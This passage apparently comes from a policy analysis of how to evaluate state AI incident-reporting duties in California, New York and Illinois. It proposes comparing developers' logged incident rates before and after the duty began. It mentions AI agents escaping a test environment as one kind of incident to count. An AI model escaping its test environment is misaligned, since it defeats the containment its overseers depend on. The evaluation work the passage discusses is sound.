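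The state AI laws don't allow such a comparison. California's duty began a year before those in New York and Illinois, but all three laws cover the same few developers, and smaller companies are too different to serve as a control group. Evaluators could instead search developers' logs from before and after the duty began for the same kinds of event, such as agents escaping a test environment, and compare the rates per million sessions. This would avoid mistaking more reports for more incidents, but it couldn't separate the effect of the duty from the effects of more capable models or the alarm that followed the Hugging Face intrusion.
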